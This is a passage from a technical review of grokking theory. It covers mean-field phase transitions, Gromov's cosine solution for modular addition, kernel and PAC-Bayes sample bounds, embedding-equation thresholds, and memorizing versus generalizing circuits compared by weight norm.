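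Rubin and colleagues compare this to vapour in a slowly shrinking vessel. Droplets form, and each one relieves some of the pressure that made it form, so liquid and vapour coexist over a range of volumes. The droplets correspond to neurons aligned with the teacher. Over a range of u above u_c, every network contains some aligned neurons and some whose overlap still fluctuates around zero. They call this range the first Gaussian mixture phase, or mixed phase. Above this range, only the side wells matter, and practically all neurons are aligned.

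This differs from the coexistence described earlier, where half of the networks were in one state and half in another. In the mixed phase, neurons fall into distinct groups but are nearly independent draws from the same distribution, so wide networks with different random seeds should contain nearly the same share of aligned neurons. The calculation therefore does not explain why, near the threshold, some seeds generalize and others fail.

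### Simulations of the cubic teacher

Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks per setting, on 50 random training sets, for 360,000 epochs each. They used five noise levels from 0.1 to 0.3 and four sizes, from N ≈ 88 and n = 375 up to N = 1,400 and n = 6,000, adjusting the other quantities to keep u fixed. Cubic learning began near σ² = 0.18, and its onset was sharper at larger sizes. Below that noise level, the distribution of overlaps over all neurons had extra weight around the teacher's direction, and it matched the predicted curve better for larger networks.

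The simulations used noise levels 0.05 apart, so by themselves they only place the transition between 0.15 and 0.20. They test the shape of the distribution well, because 200 networks of 700 neurons provide 140,000 samples of Φ, but they do not test metastability. At the transition, the ridge between the wells is only about 0.01·d high, or 1.5 for d = 150, so noise easily carries a neuron across. This helps the networks reach equilibrium, but networks of this size would hardly show hysteresis. A ridge of 15, which a neuron would cross perhaps once in three million attempts, needs d ≈ 1,500.

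The continuum approximation gives the training set and the test set the same error, so the theory cannot describe a delay between them. To look for a delay, the team trained 50 networks at each of three widths on only 600 examples, with d = 150, σ² = 0.05 and a stronger cubic part (ε = −1.2), for 7 million epochs. At N = 2,800 the distribution of overlaps had one well. At N = 1,400 and N = 700 it also had side wells, which were deeper in the narrower network. If σ_a² was 0.011 at all three widths, as the list of settings implies, the formulas above give a transition at N ≈ 2,500. This is consistent with the simulations, where the transition lies between N = 2,800 and N = 1,400, although 600 examples are far from a continuum.

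These runs also show delayed generalization. At N = 700 the test loss stayed flat or rose slightly for a long time, then dropped sharply. The narrower networks kept learning the cubic part on test data after their progress on training data had slowed. The first-order transition in the neurons and the delay occur in the same networks, but this does not show that one causes the other. Rubin and colleagues present the link as a conjecture, and their runs vary the width at a single training set size.

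### Modular addition

The second model is Gromov's two-layer network for addition modulo a prime P. The input encodes the two numbers to be added, the hidden neurons square their input, and there is one output per possible answer. The target is 1 − 1/P at the correct answer and −1/P elsewhere. The training set is the complete addition table.

With the complete table, the task is highly symmetric. Adding a constant to one of the two numbers only shifts the answer, and multiplying everything by the same nonzero number (modulo P) leaves the task unchanged. Rubin and colleagues show that the average prediction f̄ is therefore a multiple of the target y, so a single number a describes the error, f̄ − y = a·y. The value of a is −1 if the network has learned nothing and 0 if its outputs are exactly right.

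The next step writes a neuron's weights as a sum of waves. The weights that belong to the first number, listed from 0 to P − 1, consist of waves with frequencies k and amplitudes |w_k|, and those for the second number consist of waves with amplitudes |v_k|. In these variables the frequencies separate, and each has its own action:

S_k/P = ½(|w_k|² + |v_k|²) − u·a²·|w_k|²·|v_k|² + (γ/6)(|w_k|⁶ + |v_k|⁶), with u = 2σ_a²P²/(Nσ⁴).

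The last term is an extra sixth-order weight decay with strength γ, which the authors add by hand. The calculation needs a term like this because otherwise the negative middle term would dominate at large weights and S_k would have no minimum there.

Both amplitudes are equal in the wells. If x stands for their common square, then

S_k/P = x·(1 − u·a²·x + (γ/3)·x²),

which is the sixth-order free energy from the first section, with x in the role of m². The second well therefore draws level at

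u·a² = 2·√(γ/3), where x = √(3/γ).

Rubin and colleagues' worked example uses P = 401, N = 1,000, σ_a² = 0.002/N and γ = 0.0001. With a = −1, the transition condition is u = 0.01155. Since u = 0.000643/σ⁴, the transition should occur at σ² ≈ 0.236 as the noise falls. In the paper's numerical solution, the mixed phase begins at about σ² = 0.227. This 4% difference is hard to attribute to finite size, because at P = 401 the width of the wells moves the boundary by far less than 1%.

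The upper end of the mixed phase can also be calculated by hand. The error obeys a = −σ²/(λ + σ²), where λ is σ_a² times the average of |w_k|²·|v_k|². Putting this into u·a² cancels the explicit σ⁴, so the wells stay level only if λ + σ² stays at 0.236. If a share q of the neurons has left the central well at a given frequency, λ is q·3σ_a²/γ = 0.06·q. As the noise falls, q has to rise, and it reaches 1 at σ² ≈ 0.176, where a ≈ −0.75. These values are close to the paper's 0.175 and −0.7.

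Within the mixed phase a = −σ²/0.236, so the error shrinks in proportion to the noise. The error has a kink at each end of the interval but no jump, whereas the most probable amplitude of a single neuron does jump. The paper describes the 30% reduction in error over this small interval as a manifestation of grokking, but the reduction is much smaller than the rise from chance to near-perfect accuracy in trained networks. These numbers also come from solving the equation for a. The paper reports no training runs for this task and relies on Gromov's experiments, whose solution, with cosine weights, resembles the neurons in the side wells.

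The resemblance to Gromov's formula is only partial. Each neuron in that formula carries one frequency, while in this calculation every neuron beyond the mixed phase carries all 200 at the same strength. This happens because the chosen sixth-order term acts on each frequency separately, so the frequencies do not interact. The paper reports qualitatively similar results for a more natural term that acts on the weights themselves, though only with an approximate distribution.

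### Where the simplifications decide the result

In the calculation for the cubic teacher, n only appears in the ratio n/σ², so the critical n is exactly proportional to σ². The calculation therefore wrongly predicts that any number of examples is enough when there is no noise, although determining a direction in 150 dimensions takes at least about 150 examples. This error comes from the continuum approximation. According to the appendix, the approximation's errors shrink as the noise grows at a fixed n/σ², so it is least reliable at low noise. Many grokking experiments, including Gromov's, add no noise of this kind. The perceptron calculation in the previous section keeps the training examples as they are, so it avoids this problem and finds a nonzero threshold at zero noise.

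The continuum approximation gives training and test examples the same error, so it also removes memorization. The well at zero overlap contains neurons that do not point along the teacher, and is not a memorizing solution. The paper that presents the calculation describes no contest between a memorizing and a generalizing minimum and reports no simulations that demonstrate hysteresis, although *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) attributes both to it.

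For modular addition, n can't vary because the model trains on all P² pairs. With no separate test examples, the paper's description of a as a measure of test error fits only in the sense that training and test error are the same. The control parameter is the noise, and the calculation doesn't support translating it into an amount of data, because the symmetry argument that reduces the error to one number needs the complete table. If one made the translation anyway, by analogy with the cubic model, the mixed phase would extend over an increase in n of roughly a third (0.236/0.176 ≈ 1.34).

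For modular addition, the position of the transition and the width of the mixed phase depend on the sixth-order term, which was chosen "for simplicity". The noise at the transition is proportional to γ^(−1/4), where γ is the strength of that term, so it grows without limit as γ approaches zero. With γ reduced to an eighth, the mixed phase would begin at σ² ≈ 0.40 and continue down to zero noise, because λ could reach 0.48 and the neurons could keep the wells level. Some first-order transition occurs for any positive γ, but its position and the width of the mixed phase do not carry over to a network trained with ordinary weight decay.

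The equilibrium calculation also leaves out the ridge between the wells. At the transition, the ridge's height is P·(4/27)·√(3/γ), more than 10,000 with the paper's values, so noise would take a time of order e^10,000 to carry a neuron across. (In the side wells, the weights form waves with an amplitude of about 26, compared with a typical size of 1 without data.) The central well persists however large u becomes, because the quadratic term has a fixed positive coefficient. The ridge shrinks in inverse proportion to u, and u would have to be several hundred times its critical value before a run that starts with small weights could cross in practice. In this model, then, generalization becomes the most probable outcome at a data or noise level very far from the one at which training would reach it. The cubic model, with its ridge of 1.5, has hardly any gap between the two levels.

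### Finite training sets

Rubin and colleagues' network learned the cubic part of the target from n = 3,000 examples, two orders of magnitude fewer than the kernel limit requires. They conjectured that the number of examples needs to grow only in proportion to d, compared with d³ in the kernel limit, because the easily learned linear part turns the neurons in the right direction. They could not show this, since their theory determines only the ratio n/σ², not n itself. Their simulations did not settle the question either, because they varied the noise or the width and raised n only together with the other sizes.

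Two later papers from the group work with actual data. *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024), which Ringel co-wrote, describes how the similarity measures inside a network adapt to a given training set. One result fits the mean-field picture: scaling down the network's output increases the error signal that reaches the hidden layers, and this strengthens feature learning. The number of examples itself is the subject of Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*. They start from an inequality for the equilibrium posterior. Let p₀ be the probability that a random network, drawn from the distribution without data, already computes something close to the target. Then the probability after training on n examples is at most

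p₀·exp(n·k/(2σ²)),

where k is the mean squared error of random networks on the training set, a number of order one. Each example can raise the odds of a good network by a limited factor only. Learning therefore needs at least n ≈ (2σ²/k)·ln(1/p₀) examples.

The remaining step is to estimate p₀, the probability that a random network is good, by comparing three ways its neurons could be arranged. The estimates of ln(1/p₀) below are for a two-layer network with a purely cubic target and hold up to constant factors. If no neuron adapts, ln(1/p₀) is of the order of d³. If all N neurons widen their fluctuations toward the teacher, it is of the order of (Nd)^(3/4). If M neurons align with the teacher and the others stay random, the alignment contributes M·d, and producing the output from so few neurons contributes N/M. The sum is smallest for M = √(N/d), where it is about 2·√(Nd). With d = 150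 and N = 700, the three estimates are 3.4 million, 5,800 and 650, so alignment of a few neurons is by far the most probable arrangement.

The threshold for learning should then grow as √(Nd), or as d if the width is proportional to d. The earlier formula, σ²·√(u_c·dN/σ_a²), depends on N and d in the same way, though the target now has no linear part to guide learning. In simulations of two-layer networks, the threshold grew in proportion to d, measured as the n at which the alignment between the output and the target passes 0.1. The number of aligned neurons grew as √(N/d). For three-layer networks, the curves of alignment against n/d for different input sizes coincided, and the rise became sharper as d increased.

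The argument is heuristic, and it predicts how the threshold scales, but not its value or whether the transition is first-order. On the order of the transition, Rubin and colleagues refer back to the 2023 result. The inequality becomes useless as σ² approaches zero, and can become useless with the small output weights of the 2023 calculation, because the network can then overfit its training set. They leave for future work the dynamics of learning and arrangements of neurons that match the target only on the training examples. A grokking network goes through such an arrangement before it generalizes.

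## Networks for modular addition that can be solved by hand

Rubin and colleagues' calculation for modular addition assumes the complete table, so it can't predict how many of the p² pairs a network needs. Other results on the same network and its close relatives do concern the number of pairs, and they build on a solution to the task that is simple enough to write down.

### Gromov's weights

For the pair (a, b), each of the network's N hidden units adds the weight u(a) to the weight v(b), squares the sum and passes it with weight w(c) to the output for answer c. Gromov chooses waves for all three:

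u(a) = cos(2πka/p + φ), v(b) = cos(2πkb/p + ψ), w(c) = cos(2πkc/p + φ + ψ).

Each hidden unit has its own whole-number frequency k and its own random phases φ and ψ, which shift the waves sideways. The phase of the output wave must be φ + ψ.

Call the three angles A, B and C. The unit then adds (cos A + cos B)²·cos C to output c. Expanding the square gives

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½·cos 2A + ½·cos 2B + cos(A − B) + cos(A + B).

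Only the last term depends on a and b through their sum alone. Multiplying it by cos C gives

cos(A + B)·cos C = ½·cos(A + B − C) + ½·cos(A + B + C),

and because the phases are tied, A + B − C is simply 2πk(a + b − c)/p. For the correct answer this angle is a whole number of turns, so every unit contributes exactly ½, whatever its frequency and phases, and N units contribute N/2. For a wrong answer, units with different frequencies contribute with different signs, and their sum is close to zero.

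The full product contains eight more waves, each with a phase that does not cancel, such as φ + ψ or 2φ. Since the phases are random, these waves are positive as often as negative, and their sum over N units grows as √N. The signal grows as N, so it exceeds this noise in a wide enough network. If the noise follows a bell curve, a network with p = 97 gets roughly 2% of the pairs wrong with 100 hidden units and practically none with 400.

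### An exact network for p = 5

Well-chosen phases need fewer units than random ones, because they cancel the unwanted waves completely. For p = 5 the frequencies 1 and 2 are enough. Each frequency gets six units, with φ = 0°, 60°, 120°, 180°, 240° and 300°, and ψ = 4φ. Up to sign, the eight unwanted waves then have phases 2φ, 3φ (twice), 5φ, 7φ, 8φ, 10φ and 13φ. None of these multipliers is divisible by six, so each wave sums to zero over the six units. The six units with frequency k add up to 3·cos(2πk(a + b − c)/5).

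For the pair (2, 4), whose sum is 6 and whose answer is therefore 1, the outputs are:

| Candidate answer c | Units with k = 1 | Units with k = 2 | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.93 | −2.43 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.93 | −2.43 | −1.5 |
| 3 | −2.43 | 0.93 | −1.5 |
| 4 | −2.43 | 0.93 | −1.5 |

For all 25 pairs, the output is 6 at the right answer and −1.5 elsewhere. Twelve units with random phases would add noise of about 3.5 to every output, and the network would get some pairs wrong. For any odd prime p, the construction uses 3(p − 1) units, and the output at the right answer is 1.5p higher than at the others, although no weight exceeds 1. Gromov's trained networks also needed fewer units than the formula with random phases, and he attributes this to the optimizer tuning the phases.

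### What the formula proves

The formula proves that a generalizing solution exists, but it doesn't involve a training set. A network with these weights would be correct on the whole table regardless of how much of the table it was trained on, so the formula by itself doesn't give a data threshold.

Experiments disagree on whether training finds these weights. Gromov found periodic weights in his trained networks, with the output phase close to the sum of the two input phases. *Why Do You Grok?*, which uses the same architecture, reports in a footnote that gradient descent did not seem to find his solution. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) notes that Gromov did not analyse the training dynamics.

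A theorem by Morwani and colleagues, restated in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), gives a reason to expect waves. It concerns networks that maximize the margin, which is the gap between the right output and the highest wrong one for weights of a given size. With at least 4(p − 1) hidden units, every such network consists of cosine units with tied phases, and every frequency occurs in at least one unit. But the theorem assumes that the margin is measured over the complete addition table. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also analyses training on the complete table, where there are no unseen pairs to generalize to.

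Two recent proofs extend the formula to ReLU units, for which Gromov had only numerical evidence. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that the accuracy becomes perfect as the width grows, even if square waves replace the cosines. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves a similar result for cosines. A ReLU unit also produces the wave cos(A + B), but at 8/(3π²) ≈ 0.27 of the strength that a quadratic unit does, so by the noise estimate above the network needs about three times the width.

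The amount of training data needed also depends on the rule. Replacing a with any function of a, and b with any function of b, lets the formula solve tasks such as a² + b² modulo p. Gromov had no formula for a² + ab + b², and his networks needed more than 95% of the table for training to reach full accuracy on it. On a³ + ab² + b, a network trained on 90% of the table never got above 1% test accuracy.

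### Why a fixed kernel needs a constant share of the table

In the kernel limit, a network trained on n examples predicts with a weighted sum of n fixed functions,

f(x) = λ₁·K(x₁, x) + … + λₙ·K(xₙ, x).

The kernel K(x′, x) measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output for x. Its form follows from a symmetry. The starting weights are random, so nothing distinguishes the symbol for 3 from the symbol for 58, and a learner of this kind finds addition exactly as hard as a table whose rows, columns and answers someone has shuffled. For Gromov's network, the average kernel for a single output is

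K = r + s·[a = a′] + s·[b = b′] + t·[a = a′ and b = b′],

where a bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise, and r, s and t are positive constants. Two pairs are therefore similar only if they share a number in the same position.

Any p × p table of numbers splits into a constant, a part that depends on a alone, a part that depends on b alone, and a remainder whose rows and columns all sum to zero. These parts have 1, p − 1, p − 1 and (p − 1)² independent directions, which for p = 5 makes 1 + 4 + 4 + 16 = 25. The target for one output c is 1 where a + b equals c modulo p and 0 elsewhere, so every row and column contains exactly one 1. After subtracting the average 1/p, all rows and columns sum to zero, so what is left lies entirely in the remainder. Only the last term of the kernel acts on the remainder, and it treats all (p − 1)² directions alike, so the kernel does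 not favour the addition table over any other table of the same type.

On an unseen pair (a, b) the last term vanishes, and the network predicts a function of a plus a function of b. Each training pair in row a raises the output for its own answer across the whole row, and each training pair in column b does the same along the column. The right answer for the unseen pair occurs nowhere else in its row or column, so its output stays among the lowest. A network with exactly this kernel should therefore do worse than guessing on unseen pairs.

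The lower bound in *Why Do You Grok?* applies to every kernel with this symmetry. A kernel trained on n pairs predicts each output with a weighted sum of n fixed functions, which span at most n directions. Averaged over all shufflings, the target is spread evenly over the remaining (p − 1)² dimensions, so even with the best possible weights the n functions capture on average at most n/(p − 1)² of it. For p = 97 and half the table, this is 4,704/9,216, or 51%, hardly more than a network gets by fitting half the entries and outputting zero elsewhere. Since all shufflings are equally hard, the average also holds for true addition. By the theorem, a kernel trained on less than some constant share of all pairs has a mean squared error at least half that of a network that always outputs zero. In the explicit version of the bound, this share is near one half for large p.

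This bound is on squared error, and a network can have a large squared error and still rank the right answer first. *Why Do You Grok?* leaves a bound on accuracy as an open problem. The row-and-column argument suggests that accuracy is also poor, but it applies only to the average kernel.

Fitting the training set is easy in the same regime. For a version of the task that asks whether a triple (a, b, c) is correct, *Why Do You Grok?* proves that the kernel can exactly fit n triples once the hidden layer is wider than n/p, up to a logarithmic factor. The early, kernel-like part of training can thus memorize but not generalize. In the paper's experiments, the kernel measured during training changed very little until the network had fitted its examples, then changed drastically. Smaller starting weights, which force the network out of the kernel regime earlier, shrank or removed the delay between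 fitting and generalizing, although the networks then took longer to generalize.

The lower bound has no sudden threshold, because the share of the error that a kernel can remove grows in proportion to n, up to the complete table.

### Fewer examples suffice for networks with small weights

Once the hidden weights adapt, the network can build features that depend on the data, so the symmetry no longer forces it to fail. *Why Do You Grok?* shows that, for the task with pairs, on the order of p^(5/3) examples are enough to generalize, up to logarithmic factors, if the network fits all of them and its weights stay small. This is about p^(−1/3) of the table, a fraction that shrinks as p grows.

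The exponent comes from how much random noise the weights can tolerate. The argument applies to a network whose number of hidden units and margin are both proportional to p, with no weight above 1. The exact recipe for p = 5 extends to such a network, with 3(p − 1) hidden units and a margin of 1.5p. Each hidden unit multiplies three weights on the way to an output, so adding independent noise of size σ to every weight changes the outputs by about √p·σ³ when σ is above 1. The right answer still has the largest output as long as this change is smaller than p, which allows σ to be about p^(1/6).

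A solution that tolerates so much noise takes little information to specify. The PAC-Bayes framework uses this idea to bound the test error. In this framework, a weight of size 1 adds about 1/σ² to the information needed, which here is p^(−1/3). There are about p² weights, so the total is p² · p^(−1/3) = p^(5/3). A network that takes so little information to specify is unlikely to have fitted a much larger training set by chance. The proof bounds the test error by a multiple of √(p^(5/3)/n), again up to logarithms.

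For the version with triples and squared error, p² of the p³ triples suffice, up to logarithmic factors. The proof bounds how flexible the set of networks with small weights is, then uses a construction similar to Gromov's to show that this set contains a perfect solution. Since a single pair carries as much information as p triples, this is equivalent to about p pairs. However, the bound contains the factor (ln n)³. With no further constant, it is uninformative until p is around 30,000, so it describes growth rates, not networks of the usual size.

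The bounds assume that training ends at such a solution, and experiments in *Why Do You Grok?* support this assumption. With a tiny penalty on the largest weight, networks trained on 2·p^(5/3) pairs generalized for several values of p, and their largest weight did not grow with p. Without the penalty, a few weights grew with p in the triple task.

For p = 97, p^(5/3) is about 2,050 pairs, or 22% of the table. The proof leaves the constant open, so this figure's similarity to measured critical fractions means little. The scaling would be a better test, since each doubling of p should lower the sufficient share by about a fifth. Gromov's critical fraction also falls with p, whereas Bi and colleagues, who used a transformer, found the transition near the same fraction for all their primes. Neither result can refute the bound, because it only guarantees generalization above a certain number of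 training pairs. A network may still generalize with fewer.

Counting also gives a lower limit on the number of training pairs that applies to networks that learn features. If a number never occurs as the first summand in training, a learner without built-in knowledge of the symbols can't determine what it stands for. After n random pairs, a fraction of about e^(−n/p) of the numbers has not yet occurred as the first summand, so a test error of ε takes about p·ln(1/ε) pairs. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) proves a limit of this form, n > (p − 1)·(ln(1/ε) − 1), for large p and the learners it covers. For p = 97 and an error of 1%, the formula gives 346 pairs, less than 4% of the table. These results don't settle whether a number of pairs between order p and order p^(5/3) is enough.

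### Embeddings fixed by equations

Liu and colleagues derived a threshold from the training examples. Their main task is non-modular addition of the numbers 0 to p − 1, and i + j counts as the same example as j + i. Each number i has an embedding Eᵢ, a trained vector that represents it. The model adds the two embeddings, and a trained decoder network turns the sum into an answer.

Suppose the decoder fits all training examples and never gives the same output for two different inputs. Then two training pairs with the same sum must have the same embedding sum. For example, if (0, 2) and (1, 1) are both in the training set, then E₀ + E₂ = 2·E₁. Each such match gives a linear equation. All these equations hold if the embeddings are equally spaced along a line in numerical order. Shifting all the embeddings together or changing their spacing preserves the equations, so two free choices always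 remain. The critical training set is the smallest one whose equations leave only these two.

With p = 4 one can check every case. There are ten pairs, and only three sums occur twice:

- sum 2: E₀ + E₂ = 2·E₁
- sum 3: E₀ + E₃ = E₁ + E₂
- sum 4: E₁ + E₃ = 2·E₂

Adding the equations for sums 2 and 4 gives the equation for sum 3, and any two of the three imply the remaining one. For example, the training pairs (0, 2), (1, 1), (1, 3), (2, 2) and (1, 2) yield the equations for sums 2 and 4, so the embeddings are evenly spaced. The network was not trained on (0, 3), but E₀ + E₃ now equals E₁ + E₂, which the decoder has learned to map to 3, so the network also outputs 3 for (0, 3).

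A random training set forces the ruler if it contains both pairs for at least two of the three sums. Counting the possible sets gives:

| Training pairs, of 10 | Chance that the ruler is forced |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | 1% |
| 5 | 7% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 7 | 43% |
| 8 | 73% |
| 9 | 100% |

The theory also predicts how long generalization takes. Liu and colleagues replace the real training loss with the average squared violation of the equations, divided by the total squared size of the embeddings. Under gradient descent, each independent deviation from the ruler then decays exponentially at its own rate, and the slowest rate sets the time to generalize. In the example with p = 4, the slowest rate, in suitable units, is 0 with one equation, 1 with the equations for sums 2 and 4, and 2 with all three. The model therefore generalizes sooner with more data and never generalizes with too little.

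For p = 10, Liu and colleagues predict a transition at about 40% of the 55 pairs. Counting equations explains this figure. Two of the ten embeddings can be chosen freely, so determining the rest takes eight independent equations. A sum that occurs m times in the training set supplies m − 1 equations, so the total is the number of pairs minus the number of different sums. The average total over random training sets passes eight between 21 and 22 pairs, or about 39% of the 55.

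In their experiments, the time networks needed to form at least 95% of the possible coincidences rose sharply near the same 40%. The predicted times matched the measured ones only in their general trend. The agreement is also partly due to the network's design, because the network is built to add the embeddings and only has to learn where to put them. For permutations of three objects, where the network was built to multiply matrices instead of adding embeddings, the transition came at about 50%. Accuracy in that case was higher than the embeddings alone predicted, so the networks had another way to generalize.

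The criterion does not carry over to modular addition as it stands. If its equations also hold for sums that wrap around the modulus, p equal steps from one embedding to the next must lead back to the start, so each step is zero and all embeddings coincide. A network with identical embeddings could not fit its training set. In a transformer that Liu and colleagues trained on addition modulo 53, the embeddings formed a circle when the network generalized. On a circle, pairs with the same answer have embedding sums on one line through the centre, but at different distances from it. The decoder must therefore give the same answer for different sums, which the criterion rules out. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a decoder of this type would require another notion of distance.

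The count also scales differently from the threshold in trained networks. For ordinary addition with large p, it requires about 2.2·p pairs, and each number must occur at least once, which takes about ½·p·ln p random pairs. For p = 97, both requirements come to a little over 200 of the 4,753 pairs, or about 5%. In experiments on modular addition at similar sizes, the critical fractions are several times higher, so the number of equations is unlikely to limit those networks.

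### A count of equations without a second minimum

The threshold that Liu and colleagues call a phase transition is not first-order. Their simplified loss is a sum of squares of linear expressions divided by the total squared size, so every local minimum is also a global minimum. Below the threshold, the set of minima extends in more directions than the two trivial ones. Each additional pair supplies at most one new equation and removes at most one of these directions. There is no barrier to cross, no metastable state and no coexistence of phases. The probability that the last unwanted direction has disappeared does change abruptly, as in the table for p = 4.

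The binary perceptron also has a threshold that comes from counting. As examples are added, the last wrong students to be ruled out are far from the teacher, so the overlap jumps when they vanish. Here the last wrong embeddings to be ruled out come arbitrarily close to the ruler, as in a perceptron with continuous weights. Just above the threshold, the weakest deviation from the ruler decays slowly, which is also closer to a continuous transition.

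Removing training pairs shows the difference most clearly. Even when too few pairs remain for the equations to determine the ruler, the simplified loss is still zero there, so no force drives the embeddings away. A network at the ruler would stay there unless noise made it drift away gradually. The ungrokking that Varma and colleagues observed requires a force toward some other solution, such as weight decay favouring a lower-norm way to fit the few remaining examples, and the equations for the embeddings contain no such force.

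## Memorizing and generalizing solutions compared by cost

Assigning a cost to each solution adds the force that the embedding equations lack and gives another way to derive a data threshold. Suppose two solutions fit the training set, one by storing the examples and the other by implementing the rule. Each additional example raises the cost of storage, but the rule already covers it. Storage therefore has the lower cost when there are few examples, and the preferred solution changes to the rule once there are enough examples for the two costs to cross. Both solutions exist on both sides of the crossing. Grokking requires this coexistence, and the binary perceptron does not allow it.

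### Cost as weight norm

Varma and colleagues compare solutions by the size of the weights they need. A network that answers every training example correctly can still lower its loss by scaling up its logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities, which makes it more confident. Larger logits require larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. A circuit (a mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into logits) is efficient if it produces large logits with a small weight norm |θ|, the length of the weight vector. The critical dataset size is the number of training examples n at which the memorizing and generalizing circuits are equally efficient.

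It follows that the strength of weight decay drops out. Let P be the norm that a circuit needs for logits of a standard size. In a simple network with κ layers of weights, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ, so a circuit of strength s has norm s^(1/κ)·P. Training then minimizes

ℓ(s) + (γ/2)·s^(2/κ)·P²,

where ℓ is the error on the training examples and γ the strength of weight decay. For any positive γ, the circuit with the smaller P reaches the lower minimum. The crossing lies where P_mem(n) = P_gen, a condition that doesn't contain γ.

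Varma and colleagues tested the premise on one-layer transformers for addition modulo 113. They trained networks on random labels to get ones that only memorize, and on large datasets to get ones that only generalize, checking that over 95% of the size of the latter's logits came from the waves cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). For logits of a given size, the norm of the memorizing networks rose with n, while that of the generalizing networks stayed flat. Results varied a lot across seeds, though, and at the extremes some memorizing networks were more efficient than generalizing ones. Random labels may also overstate the norm needed to memorize, because they remove a shortcut. With true labels, (a, b) and (b, a) have the same answer, so a network can store both as one entry.

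Comparing the costs of the two solutions doesn't show when one will replace the other. To model the delay, Varma and colleagues simulated two fixed lookup tables, one memorizing and one generalizing, and let gradient descent adjust their strengths. They gave the memorizing table twice the norm of the generalizing one, and gave the generalizing table a starting value 200 times smaller. The generalizing table began to grow noticeably only around step 2,500 and then replaced the memorizing one. With equal starting values there was no delay. So they built in the slow growth of the generalizing circuit, and its lower cost explains only why it eventually replaces the memorizing one. The account also depends on weight decay, but Power and colleagues and Gromov saw grokking without it. Varma and colleagues speculate that gradient descent itself similarly favors efficient circuits.

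### When a crossing produces a jump

Costs can cross without any jump in the solution, because a network can contain some of each circuit. Varma and colleagues prove a theorem about this for circuits that give identical outputs on the training set. The training error then depends only on the total strength, and weight decay decides how to divide it. The penalty is proportional to

P_gen²·s_gen^(2/κ) + P_mem²·s_mem^(2/κ).

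If κ is at least 2, the more efficient circuit gets all of the strength. If κ is below 2, each circuit gets a share proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)), where P is its norm. The simulation used κ = 1.2, which makes the exponent −3, so a memorizing circuit with twice the norm of the generalizing circuit gets one ninth of the total strength.

At the crossing itself the arithmetic is easy. With both norms and the total strength set to 1:

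| κ | Penalty for one circuit alone | Penalty for an even split | As n passes the crossing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | the mixture shifts gradually |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | a jump without a ridge |
| 3 | 1 | 1.26 | a jump with a ridge in between |

Only the last row resembles the first-order transition of the worked example, and even that row has a problem. At κ = 3, each pure state is a local minimum for every n, because adding a small amount s of the other circuit incurs a penalty proportional to s^(2/3), which outweighs any gain proportional to s when s is small enough. A network that had learned the rule would therefore keep it under gradient descent, however few examples remained.

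The layer-counting argument gives κ = 3 for Gromov's network, whose output grows as the cube of its weights, and a transformer also has more than two layers of weights. So one would expect a jump, and one would expect the network to keep the rule when data are cut. Varma and colleagues observed no jump, and their networks lost the rule when data were cut.

### Networks that lose the rule or learn half of it

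In the cutting experiment for modular addition, Varma and colleagues used seven training-set sizes between 390 and 1,494 pairs, with ten seeds each. Training accuracy stayed at 100% throughout. Test accuracy collapsed with the smallest sets, and some runs with 800 to 1,000 pairs, or 6–8% of the table, settled near 70%. They repeated the experiment on nine other tasks, including permutations. Test accuracy dropped in many cases, often to nearly zero, and for most tasks the training-set size at which it dropped did not depend on weight decay.

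One network, trained on 1,532 pairs from random initial weights, reached a test accuracy of about 55% after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. Then its weight norm suddenly fell and its test accuracy rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect that training had found a more efficient generalizing circuit.

The threshold in these experiments depends on the starting point. A run from random weights needed about 2,000 pairs to reach 70%, while cut networks needed 800 to 1,000. This difference is in the direction hysteresis would produce.

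But hysteresis at a first-order transition comes with a jump at each end, and the networks whose training sets were cut changed smoothly. Varma and colleagues measured how much the generalizing and memorizing circuits each contributed to the correct logit. The ratio of the generalizing contribution to the memorizing one rose steadily with n over six orders of magnitude, and for a given weight norm, test accuracy also rose smoothly. They suggest that the generalizing circuit may overtake the memorizing one on a gradually growing number of inputs.

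They attribute the gap to the two procedures finding different circuits. A network trained on the full table has probably found an efficient version of the rule, so it can keep the rule when trained on less data. For this reason, they call the critical dataset size "an oversimplified concept". Another of their checks is consistent with this explanation. At every size, networks first trained on the full table ended with a lower training loss than those that started from random weights, even at sizes where the rule was lost. Starting from the full table therefore led to better solutions in general, not just ones that generalized better.

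Adding examples back to a network that has lost the rule, until it recovers, would help to decide whether the transition is first-order. If the network recovers at the data size where it lost the rule, there is only a crossing. Varma and colleagues compared networks whose training data had been cut with newly initialized ones, which confounds the direction of the change in data size with the quality of the circuit. The current evidence favours a smooth crossing with a threshold that varies from run to run. It does not exclude a first-order transition, because in the worked example, too, the state with the rule disappears even without noise once a exceeds 4/3. But it counts against models in which the rule remains a local minimum at any data size, such as the binary perceptron and the two-circuit model with κ = 3.

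### Cost as volume: the learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, a Bayesian theory developed by Sumio Watanabe, measures cost by volume instead of norm. The free energy F of a solution is here minus the logarithm of the total posterior weight of the region around it, without division by the system's size. For large n,

F ≈ n·L + λ·ln n,

where L is the solution's average loss per example and λ its learning coefficient. A solution with a lower F holds more of the posterior.

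The learning coefficient λ describes how fast the volume around a solution shrinks as the tolerated excess loss decreases. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby weights whose loss exceeds the solution's by less than ε, then V(ε) shrinks as ε^λ, up to logarithmic factors. For a single weight with loss w², the tolerated range is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ = ½. A loss of w⁴ gives λ = ¼, and a weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ. In the simplest case, λ is half the number of independent directions in which the loss rises quadratically. After n examples, the posterior suppresses weights whose excess loss is much above 1/n, so the remaining volume is about n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm gives the term λ·ln n.

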